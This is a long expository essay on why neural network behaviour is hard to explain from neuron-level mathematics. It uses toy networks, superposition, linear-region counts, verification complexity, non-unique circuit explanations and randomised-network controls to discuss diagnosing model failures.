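# Why neural network behaviour is hard to explain from the mathematics of individual neurons, and what that means for diagnosing failures

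## What is known about a trained network, and what is missing

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, called neurons, and numerical connections between them. A training procedure runs the network on examples and gradually adjusts the connections until the outputs are good enough. No programmer writes the rules the network follows. The trained network is a very long list of numbers and a fixed sequence of steps for multiplying and adding with them. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are networks of this kind.

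In an October 2023 post about its research, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, wrote that its researchers understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly, since each neuron performs simple arithmetic, but "we don't understand why those mathematical operations result in the ...". According to the post, this makes it hard to diagnose failures, to know how to fix them, and to certify that a model is truly safe.

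Anthropic later announced a possible solution, a method that replaces neurons with other units of analysis. But *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still reports only a limited understanding of how these models arrive at their answers. It describes existing explanations as partial and says they cover processes simpler than the models' high-level abilities.

### The arithmetic

A neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function f:

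a = f(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b)

The value a is the neuron's activation on that input. A common choice for f is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons come in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training sets the weights w and the constants b. For a language model, the main training task is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it.

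Current language models use a design called the transformer, in which each token of the text has a running vector, the residual stream. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a transformer so small that its whole computation fits on three lines:

h(0) = xE + P

h(1) = h(0) + attention(h(0))

scores = h(1)·U

Here E turns the tokens x into vectors, P adds information about their positions, attention moves information from one position to another, and U turns the final vector into a score for each possible output. Full-size models repeat the middle line many times and alternate attention with layers of neurons, called MLP layers. Each layer reads the stream and adds its result to it. A late layer can therefore use the results of earlier layers, but it receives them all added together.

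Whoever holds the weights can inspect all of this. Anthropic compared the situation with neuroscience, where researchers also try to explain behaviour from neurons, and pointed out that experiments on artificial networks are far easier because researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any input. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that many leading developers don't release their weights and training data, so outsiders can study only the behaviour of those models.

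### A network small enough to see whole

Consider a network with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, two neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, but neither h1 nor h2 computes this alone. h1 counts the inputs that are on. h2 is the excess of that count over one, so it is active only when both inputs are on. The output is h1 minus twice h2. This calculation needs the ReLU, because without it the formula reduces to y = 2 − (x1 + x2), which gives 2 instead of 0 when both inputs are off.

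This network has only nine numbers, six weights and three constants (two of them zero), so anyone can keep it in mind. A large language model has billions of connections, according to Ku and colleagues. A person who read one weight per second without sleeping would need almost 32 years to read the first billion. Understanding the weights would take even more work than reading them, because even the toy network made sense only when we looked at h1 and h2 together, and nothing in a large model's list of weights marks which neurons belong together.

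### What counts as an explanation

One could explain why the small network outputs 1 when only x1 is on by writing out the sums. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the "straightforward explanation". It exists for every network and every input, and it is a formal proof that the input produces the output. They think it is usually a bad explanation, since it is neither concise nor illuminating. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) similarly argues that a language model could in principle be written as a single giant function, but that the formula by itself would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context.

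Ayonrinde and Jaburi use compression to describe what a good explanation has that the record lacks. In their view, someone understands a set of observations when they have something shorter from which they can reproduce the observations or predict new ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that being shorter is not enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand.

According to the philosopher of science Woodward (1997), an explanation must also relate an outcome to its alternatives by answering a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills don't explain why he did not become pregnant, because the outcome would have been the same without them.

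The encyclopedia reports an objection to this account from Franklin-Hall and Weslake, which is that the most detailed description will always answer the most what-if questions, so it should always be the best explanation. This objection matters more for neural networks than for most things, because a complete copy of the weights answers every such question about the network. One can change an input or a weight and run the network again. By Woodward's requirement alone, then, nothing would be missing from an explanation that consisted only of the weights.

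Some philosophers accept something close to this. Elliott Sober, in the encyclopedia's account, holds that extra low-level detail does an explanation no harm beyond making it explain too much. Michael Strevens would instead remove every detail that makes no difference to whether the event happens. For example, most of the physics that determines exactly how a window breaks has no bearing on whether it breaks. Strevens's approach suits this problem better, because an engineer who wants to know why a model gave a wrong answer seldom cares about the ninth decimal place of its scores. *Mechanistic?* (2024) argues on similar grounds that complete explanations of complicated causal systems would be burdensome and even counterproductive. In what follows, an explanation has to be much shorter than the network and give correct answers about what would happen if something were different.

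Gross and colleagues measured how much computation such an explanation can save when proving a model's accuracy, and how much weaker the resulting guarantee is. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and running a model on all of them takes roughly 2^47 arithmetic operations. This gives its exact accuracy (99.92% on average) but doesn't show how it works. They then examined one model in detail and found that it pays more attention to larger numbers, with each increase of one multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and copies whatever it attends to, while position hardly matters. Summary measurements on the other models were consistent with this. A proof that used part of this structure needed only about 2^25 operations, some four million times fewer, but could guarantee an accuracy of only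 95.3%. Proofs that relied more on the explanation needed even fewer operations, and one of them guaranteed only about 70%. The guarantees were weaker because the explanation, though right in outline, was incomplete, and the proofs had to assume the worst about what it left out.

An explanation can also get every output right and still be wrong about the network. Here is another network for the same task:

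h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

This network gives the same four answers as before without counting. Its h1 responds to "the first and not the second", and h2 to the reverse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if its outputs match the network's, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too. The difference matters in practice once the inputs go beyond those tested. If both inputs are 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network outputs 0.

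How closely an explanation must fit a model depends on what it is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a rough explanation may be enough for monitoring a model or steering its behaviour, but that a guarantee about a safety-critical system may require a far more precise one. An explanation that is good enough for diagnosis may therefore be much too imprecise for certification.

There may also be no short, accurate explanation for some of what a large model does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that such explanations always exist the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which they offer as a conjecture and do not argue for. They worry that a model might depend on concepts that no human could understand, however they were translated. If there were many such concepts, people could still inspect all the weights, but doing so would not help them understand the model.

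### Where the gap lies

*The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982) distinguishes three levels at which one can understand a machine that processes information. These levels help locate the gap. The neuroscientist David Marr used a cash register as the example. At the level of computational theory, one asks what the machine does and why. It adds, because addition is the operation that fits our ideas about shopping, such as the idea that the order of the goods should not affect the bill. At the level of representation and algorithm, one asks how it adds, perhaps with decimal digits and carrying. At the level of implementation, one asks what physically carries out the steps, which could be cogs or transistors.

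The levels constrain one another only loosely. The two networks above have the same task but use different algorithms, and either could run on any computer.

For a large language model, the bottom level is in hand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers know essentially all there is to know, formally, about the matrix multiplications and the hardware that performs them. Something is known at the top as well, since people wrote down the training objective. The algorithm in the middle is largely missing. (Usage varies. Ku and colleagues file artificial neurons and circuits under implementation, where Ayonrinde and Jaburi keep that level for the bare arithmetic. The disagreement is about labels, since both pairs of hands are reaching for the same unknown steps.)

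In the 1950s and 1960s, physiologists found single cells in animals that responded to very specific things, including apparent "bug detectors" in the frog's retina. Marr, like others in the field, expected that more such work would explain the brain. By the 1970s these discoveries had stopped, and this disappointment led Marr to the scheme. Marr came to think that trying to understand perception from neurons alone was "like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers". Marr gave the example of a cell that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother. If we really understood such a cell, we could program it, but from finding one we would learn only that it exists, not why it exists or how to build it from simpler cells.

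Marr made a similar complaint about early artificial intelligence. Researchers wrote programs by hand that performed a task using rules of thumb, and they treated each program as a theory of the task. Often they could find out whether a program would handle a particular case only by running it. Having a program's complete code has never guaranteed understanding it, but the problem is much worse for neural networks because they have no author who can explain them.

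### Two causes of one failure

Someone who asks why a model failed may want to know the mechanistic cause or the training cause. The mechanistic cause is whatever inside the network produces the behaviour on a given input. The training cause is the data, reward or procedure that made the network acquire the behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wesley Salmon made much the same distinction for explanations in general, between tracing an event's causal history and describing the internal mechanism that accounts for its nature. In 1963 the biologist Niko Tinbergen proposed four questions about animal behaviour, one of which concerns internal mechanism. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adapts all four to AI.

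A failure of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, shows how much the two answers can differ. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when the answer was 29. Ku and colleagues, who describe the result, attribute it to the training objective. A system trained to predict text should do better when the correct output is common text, and 30 presumably appears more often than 29. By the same reasoning, GPT-4 should decode a cipher more accurately when the hidden text is a likely sentence. It decoded 51% of such messages correctly, compared with 13% when the hidden text was an unlikely string of words.

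This training explanation is good because it is short and predicted failures in tasks that have little else in common. However, it is inferred from behaviour, and testing it directly would require retraining the model on text in which 29 was as common as 30. It also doesn't identify which neurons or layers bias the count towards 30. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) states the general rule that tracing a behaviour to the data does not explain how it is implemented.

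The two kinds of cause suggest different repairs. Someone who knows the training cause can change the data or the reward and train again, but intervening inside the existing network requires knowing the mechanistic cause. In a deployed product, the fault may also lie outside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that people use systems that combine a model with prompts, tools and sometimes other models, so an explanation of the model alone may not account for what the system does.

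### Features, circuits and interventions

The search for mechanistic causes is called mechanistic interpretability. Much of its vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of the image classifier InceptionV1. A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents. It may correspond to a single neuron, but in general it corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. In the counting network above, "both inputs are on" is a feature with its own neuron, while "exactly one input is on" is the direction h1 − 2·h2. Directions matter because single neurons can be polysemantic, responding to several apparently unrelated things. They also matter because a network may use overlapping directions to represent more features than it has neurons, a hypothesis known as superposition.

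A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable part of a network's computation. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that somewhat resembles the exactly-one network. Neurons for left-facing dog heads and neurons for right-facing ones inhibit each other over several layers, and later neurons respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues held such findings to a demanding standard, under which someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effects of editing its weights.

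It is easy to find activations that correlate with some property of the input, but harder to show that the network uses them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Jacqueline Harding, therefore say that activations represent a property only if they meet two conditions besides correlation. Removing the information must harm the network's performance, and inserting it where it does not belong must cause predictable errors. Researchers have a standard intervention for testing each condition.

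Ablation means switching a component off, or fixing its value, to see what changes. Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the attention calculation to zero in their 151 models, and average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, which is good evidence that position plays no part in the task. But ablations can mislead when the inputs are badly chosen. In the counting network, fixing h2 at zero changes nothing for three of the four input combinations. When both inputs are on, the output changes from the correct 0 to 2. An experimenter who left out that case would conclude that h2 does nothing.

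Activation patching replaces activations from one run of a network with those from another. The counting network outputs 0 when both inputs are on and 1 when only x1 is on. Copying h2 from the x1-only run into the run with both inputs on changes the output to 2, and copying h1 instead changes it to −1. The output becomes 1 only when both are copied, so both neurons are causes of the behaviour and neither produces it alone. Two neurons give three combinations to try, but n neurons give 2^n − 1. That is too many to test long before n reaches the size of a language model, so researchers have to decide in advance which combinations to test.

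## Mathematical limits on reading behaviour from neurons

Nobody can test every combination of neurons in a large network, but a better method might make that unnecessary. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved several results about how much such a method could achieve. Nearly all of these results concern small or idealised networks, and some apply to large trained networks much better than others.

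### More features than neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied what happens when a network has more features to store than numbers to store them in. Their network takes a list x of n feature values, compresses it into a shorter list h of m numbers, and tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, measures how far h points along each direction. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, giving more weight to more important features.

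Suppose there are three features and only two hidden numbers, with b = 0. The three directions can be spaced evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

feature 1: (1, 0)

feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)

feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The overlap of two directions is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Here each direction has an overlap of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the other two.

| x | h | WᵀWx | x′ |
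|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (0, 0, 1) | (−0.5, −0.87) | (−0.5, −0.5, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly, because the ReLU removes the negative overlaps. When two are active, it recovers each at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel, and the output is the same as if none were active.

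Someone who sees only the first hidden number can't tell whether feature 2 or feature 3 is active, because it is −0.5 for both. A reading of 0.5 could mean features 1 and 2 together, features 1 and 3 together, or feature 1 alone at half strength. The second hidden number distinguishes all of these cases, but both numbers are the same when all three features are active as when none are.

How the first number responds to each feature is also partly arbitrary. If we turn all three directions by 90 degrees, WᵀW and every output stay the same, but the first number becomes 0 for feature 1, −0.87 for feature 2 and 0.87 for feature 3. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for layers with a nonlinear function, which sets the individual numbers apart from other directions and makes features somewhat more likely to line up with them. The two hidden numbers here are not neurons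 in this strict sense, and are more like the entries of a transformer's residual stream than the units of its MLP layers.

Storing features this way is worthwhile only if they are rarely active at the same time. If each of the three is active independently in 10% of inputs, then about 10% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active in 1% of inputs, this falls to about 1%. Elhage and colleagues saw the effect when they trained networks with five features and two hidden numbers. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a positive overlap of about 0.31, which the ReLU does not remove by itself, but a negative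 b can push it below zero so that the ReLU does. A network without the ReLU never benefits from storing features this way, since it cannot remove overlaps.

Large networks have thousands of dimensions, which leave far more room than two. A space of d dimensions has only d directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number at nearly right angles grows exponentially with d. This can be shown with random directions, where each of the d entries is equally likely to be +1/√d or −1/√d. The overlap of two such directions is the average of d random values of +1 or −1, which is usually close to zero. The chance that the size of the overlap exceeds a tolerance ε is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). N directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds the tolerance is less than N²·exp(−dε²/2). This bound is no more than 1 when N is at most exp(dε²/4), so a set of N directions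 with every overlap within the tolerance must exist. With a tolerance of 0.2, there are at least about 22,000 such directions in 1,000 dimensions and about 485 million in 2,000.

Large models have room for superposition, but that doesn't show that they use it. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". For their experiments, they decided in advance what the features were, how rarely each occurred and how much it mattered. Nobody has such a list for a language model. Elhage and colleagues also could not settle on a definition of a feature. Their working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular.

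A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. If it stores two features in two neurons as perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, but a rotation separates the features completely. In late 2026 some researchers went further and argued that the neurons of large models are much less mixed than the superposition hypothesis suggests.

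If superposition does occur, it makes the weights misleading as well as the activations. In the triangle above, the combined weight from feature 2 to the output for feature 1 is −0.5. Someone reading the weights might conclude that feature 2 suppresses feature 1, when the two are unrelated and only share space. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider such weights a central obstacle to moving from explaining one example to explaining how the model works in general. On a single input, most of the spurious connections come from inactive features, so they have no effect. It may therefore be feasible to explain one failure long before anyone can explain the whole model.

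### Simple steps in many layers

Even if every neuron followed a simple rule, a network with many layers could still do something very complicated. The counting network from the previous section shows how this begins. Its output depends only on the sum of its inputs, rising from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 0 to 1, and falling back to 0 as the sum goes on to 2. In effect it folds a line in half. Rescaled to a single input between 0 and 1, it becomes

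t(x) = ReLU(2x) − 2·ReLU(2x − 1)

If we feed the output into a copy of the same two neurons, the graph has two peaks instead of one, and four straight pieces instead of two. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces, so ten layers, with 20 neurons in total, give 1,024. The same 20 neurons in one layer could give at most 21, because each would add at most one bend.

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, extended this folding construction to any number of inputs. Take a network with k inputs and L layers of n neurons, where n is a multiple of k. With suitable weights it divides its inputs into at least

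(n/k)^(k(L−1)) × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)]

regions and computes a different linear formula in each. (C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n.) The number of layers is in the exponent. There is also a ceiling of 2^N regions for N neurons in total, since each region corresponds to a pattern of neurons being on or off.

This makes it hard to interpret a late neuron from the inputs that activate it. Suppose a neuron comes after the ten folds and is active whenever it receives a number above 0.9. In terms of the original input, it is active on 512 separate intervals. Someone who collected examples of what activates it would see no pattern until they noticed the folding. After that, "fold ten times and check whether the result is above 0.9" would be a short, complete explanation. The number of regions determines how long an explanation would be if it listed every case, but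 a shorter one may exist.

Trained networks may not fold their inputs like this at all. The construction needs carefully chosen weights, and Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that random weights typically don't produce it. On average, the number of regions in a given volume grows no faster than the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, however many layers there are. They also trained networks on images of handwritten digits and counted the regions in two-dimensional slices through the space of possible images. The count began at about half the square of the number of neurons and changed little in training, and it stayed at a similar level when the networks had to memorise random data. To create exponentially many regions, neurons have to switch on and off repeatedly as the input changes, which takes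 either very large or very well coordinated weights. Random initialisation doesn't produce such weights, and training seems to have trouble finding them.

*Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports counts of every region in some small networks, including one with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons. By the formula above, the maximum for a network of this shape is at least 34.7 million regions. It had about 1,150 before training, and the largest average after training on randomly labelled points was about 4,300. In another experiment, three-layer networks were trained to reproduce functions made of straight pieces. For a function with four pieces, at least two neurons are needed in theory, but the smallest network that succeeded had 108. No network succeeded with 24 pieces, although the largest had 192 neurons and the theoretical minimum was six.

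I would not infer from this that trained networks are simple. Hanin and Rolnick's bound has the number of inputs in the exponent, and for a network with more inputs than neurons it is 2^N, which is too large to rule anything out. Their proof also assumes limits on the weights that training might break. A low region count can mean that training failed. When Qi and colleagues trained the 32-neuron-wide network on 10,000 randomly labelled points, it ended up with about 41 regions and no useful boundary between the classes. These results are about plain ReLU networks, whereas transformers also contain attention, which is not piecewise linear.

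### Questions that take too long to answer

An engineer may only need to know whether any input in some range leads to a forbidden output, not why the network behaves as it does. For a ReLU network, once we fix which neurons are on and which are off, the network is linear, and standard methods can quickly find whether such an input exists for that pattern. Repeating this for every pattern always answers the question, but n neurons have up to 2^n patterns.

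Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed "yes" answer can be checked quickly, but a method that always found the answer quickly would also give fast solutions to many other problems that computer scientists believe have none. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired flaws in the proof and agreed with its conclusion.

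The proof starts from a logic puzzle called 3SAT. The puzzle has a number of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three things to hold, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The question is whether any choice of values meets every condition. This problem is known to be NP-complete, and a small network can encode any instance of it, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

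not(x) = 1 − x

or(x1, x2, x3) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3)

The "or" formula gives 0 when all three inputs are 0, and 1 when at least one is 1. A final unit adds the results for all the conditions. With 50 conditions, the network can output 50 only if some choice of values meets them all, so anyone who could quickly tell whether it ever outputs 50 could quickly solve the puzzle.

One difficulty is that a network accepts fractions. The conditions "A is true" and "A is false" contradict each other, but if A is 0.5 and each condition repeats its one requirement three times, the "or" formula gives 1 for both. The construction therefore needs another component:

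bool(x) = ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1)

For a small positive ε, this equals ε only when x is 0 or 1, so requiring it to equal ε for every variable excludes fractional values. One of the flaws in the original proof was its treatment of values between 0 and 1.

Each neuron in this network has a known role in a known logical formula, yet it can still be infeasible to find out whether the network ever produces a certain output. Understanding every neuron would therefore not be enough to make certification easy. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. They also showed that it becomes easy if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, which confirms that the difficulty comes from the on-off choices.

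However, NP-completeness describes only the worst case. It means that some networks are hard to check if P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe. The networks in the proof were built only to encode puzzles, and a network trained to do something useful may be much easier to check. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of 45 prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, which allow up to 2^300 patterns of active and inactive neurons, but their program could ignore many of the neurons during its search. This result doesn't show that large networks are easy to check, and the only way to find out whether a particular network is easy is to try.

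Searching for circuits involves similarly large numbers. A network with two inputs, two layers of five neurons and one output has 40 connections, and about 1.1 trillion ways to choose some of them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, worked with networks of this size and had to skip every circuit that kept more than about 70% of the components. They describe a complete search as intractable for complex models, citing Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, who studied the computational complexity of finding circuits. They also take that work to suggest that mechanistic interpretability may have fundamental limits. In practice, researchers mostly decide whether to keep each component one at a time. This makes the search feasible, but it can miss components that matter only in combination, as h1 and h2 did in the counting network. Researchers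 are still working on methods with provable guarantees, such as the automated circuit discovery in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

### Many explanations for one network

If a search succeeds, the explanation it finds may be one of many. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two layers of three neurons on the exactly-one task from the previous section, then looked for every explanation that passed the usual tests.

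The researchers first searched for circuits by running every possible subset of the network's parts as a network of its own, and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. They found about 536 labellings per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 explanations in total for a network with seven units.

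They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tested for it with a form of activation patching, in which replacing the activations that supposedly hold one of the algorithm's variables should change the output as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and they fitted the network in a total of 159 different ways.

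The comparing network from the previous section, whose output is h1 + h2, illustrates how this can happen. Its last step can be described as either "or" or "exactly one". Both descriptions are correct on all four possible inputs, because h1 and h2 are never active together. An experimenter can force both neurons on, but the output is then 2, and the experimenter still has to decide whether 2 counts as a yes.

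These numbers exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons. But other networks had the same problem. When they widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The evidence for language models is less systematic, but Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, report that different methods of circuit analysis can yield different circuits for the same behaviour.

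Engineers can reasonably accept an explanation that lets them predict and control a network, even if other explanations would do as well, as long as those explanations agree on everything the engineers care about. Physicists do something similar with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and use whichever is convenient. But explanations of a network are tested only on certain inputs and interventions, and two that agree on those may predict different results from a repair.

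The other reply is to make the tests stricter, which depends largely on what counts as a match between network and algorithm. The patching test just described is based on the theory of causal abstraction, in which a network implements an algorithm if the two can be mapped to each other so that intervening on one has the same effect as the matching intervention on the other. Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, in which variables correspond to directions in the network's activations, but the definition doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any mapping is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it.

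The proof makes some assumptions, which the paper describes as mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. No layer may lose information about the input, and every layer must be able to produce every output. The network must also be large enough to hold each of the algorithm's variables in the right order. Roughly, the result follows because the activations in a layer then identify the input completely. An unrestricted mapping can use them to look up the value the algorithm's variable should have, and it can turn a changed value back into activations that lead to the required output. The mapping can therefore do the computation that is attributed to the network.

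Such mappings can be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a task in which a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With a sufficiently complex mapping, a simple algorithm for the task perfectly matched untrained models with random weights. It also matched the two smallest models after training, though less exactly, even though they never learn the task. Linear mappings, by contrast, came close to a perfect match in the largest model only after full training, and the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task.

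This is a good argument for limiting the mappings, but it leaves open which limit is right. There is evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, and a linear test would miss it. In a smaller network trained to compare pairs of inputs, certain variables seemed to become hard to find in the third layer with linear mappings, but could be found in every layer with non-linear ones. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between complexity and accuracy. They point out that their theorem shows only that a perfect mapping exists, by what they call extreme overfitting, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. One of the algorithms they tried never matched the network more than about half the time.

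The strictest limit would allow variables only in single neurons. This would be more attractive if neurons in large models turned out to have clear individual roles. But it would not make explanations unique, because the hundreds of labellings that Méloux and colleagues found for each circuit already assigned every gate to a single neuron. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including a causal reason for each part it leaves out, and to pass several kinds of test. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

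## Experiments on systems whose workings are known or fully recovered

If many explanations can fit one network, researchers need a way to check whether their methods find a true one. They can test the methods on a system that somebody already understands. Researchers have done this with a computer chip, networks with random weights, networks built to run a known program, and small trained networks that they reverse-engineered almost completely.

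### A computer chip studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used the methods that neuroscientists use on animals to study the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors so that a computer could simulate them all. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to start three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour.

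They chose a chip because engineers can explain it at every level. It repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two stored numbers to an arithmetic unit that adds them. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A good method should bring a researcher closer to this description.

In an experiment analogous to ablation, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

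| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude from the 186 that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors, because each transistor belongs to some simple operation that any program may use. Suppose a transistor carries a one from a certain digit to the next when the chip adds two numbers. If only Donkey Kong needs that carry before its first frame, disabling the transistor will stop only Donkey Kong from starting. The experimenter would be right that the game needs the transistor, but would not know what the transistor does or whether a fourth game would need it.

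Other methods did no better. A few transistors were strongly "tuned" to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as some brain cells are to a stimulus, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording present directly helps set that brightness. A statistical test of which regions influence which found some real connections and missed others. A technique that condenses the activity of all the transistors into a few signals picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but identifying these explains very little about how the chip computes.

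Jonas and Kording acknowledge several limits to the analogy between the chip and the brain. A small team designed the chip, whereas the brain evolved. Brains do far more in parallel, and a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. The experiments also covered only the start of three games. Jonas and Kording think that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation.

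Another objection matters more for neural networks. A processor is a general-purpose machine, and the difference between Donkey Kong and Pitfall lies in the games' programs, which are stored outside it. Nobody could find the cause of that difference by studying transistors alone. A neural network has no separate program, because its weights hold whatever it has learned, so a neuron could in principle be specific to one behaviour. In other respects the chip was an easy case, since it is deterministic and has one type of transistor and clearly separated modules. With networks, as with the chip, an experimenter who can record everything can still infer a false function from a correct ablation result.

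### Controls with nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal was linked to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 1,000 unrelated places has a 5% chance of a false positive, about 50 will seem to respond.

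In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem in a worse form. Their equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, yet many popular methods still return plausible explanations for it. Correcting for the number of tests removes some of these false findings, but others are well above chance and survive it.

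They propose comparing each finding with the same analysis of many randomised copies of the network. For a method that produces a score, the test is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is about 0.01, which occurs when the trained network beats them all.

They applied the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activations. One set of probes was trained to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, a language model from Google. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For identifying parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers did better than those on the copies.

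A probe can beat guessing on a random network because the network scrambles its input without erasing it. A review that contains "awful" produces different activations from one that contains "superb", whatever the weights are. The result shows only that a probe can beat guessing when the network has learned nothing. It doesn't show that BERT lacks a representation of sentiment, and BERT's advantage over the random copies grew in later layers.

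Some findings pass the test. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time Méloux and colleagues kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The word vectors accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Activations after the random layers accounted for about 38%, and those after the trained layers for clearly more. The trained layers do add some information about location, but much of what a probe finds at the end of the network was already in the word vectors.

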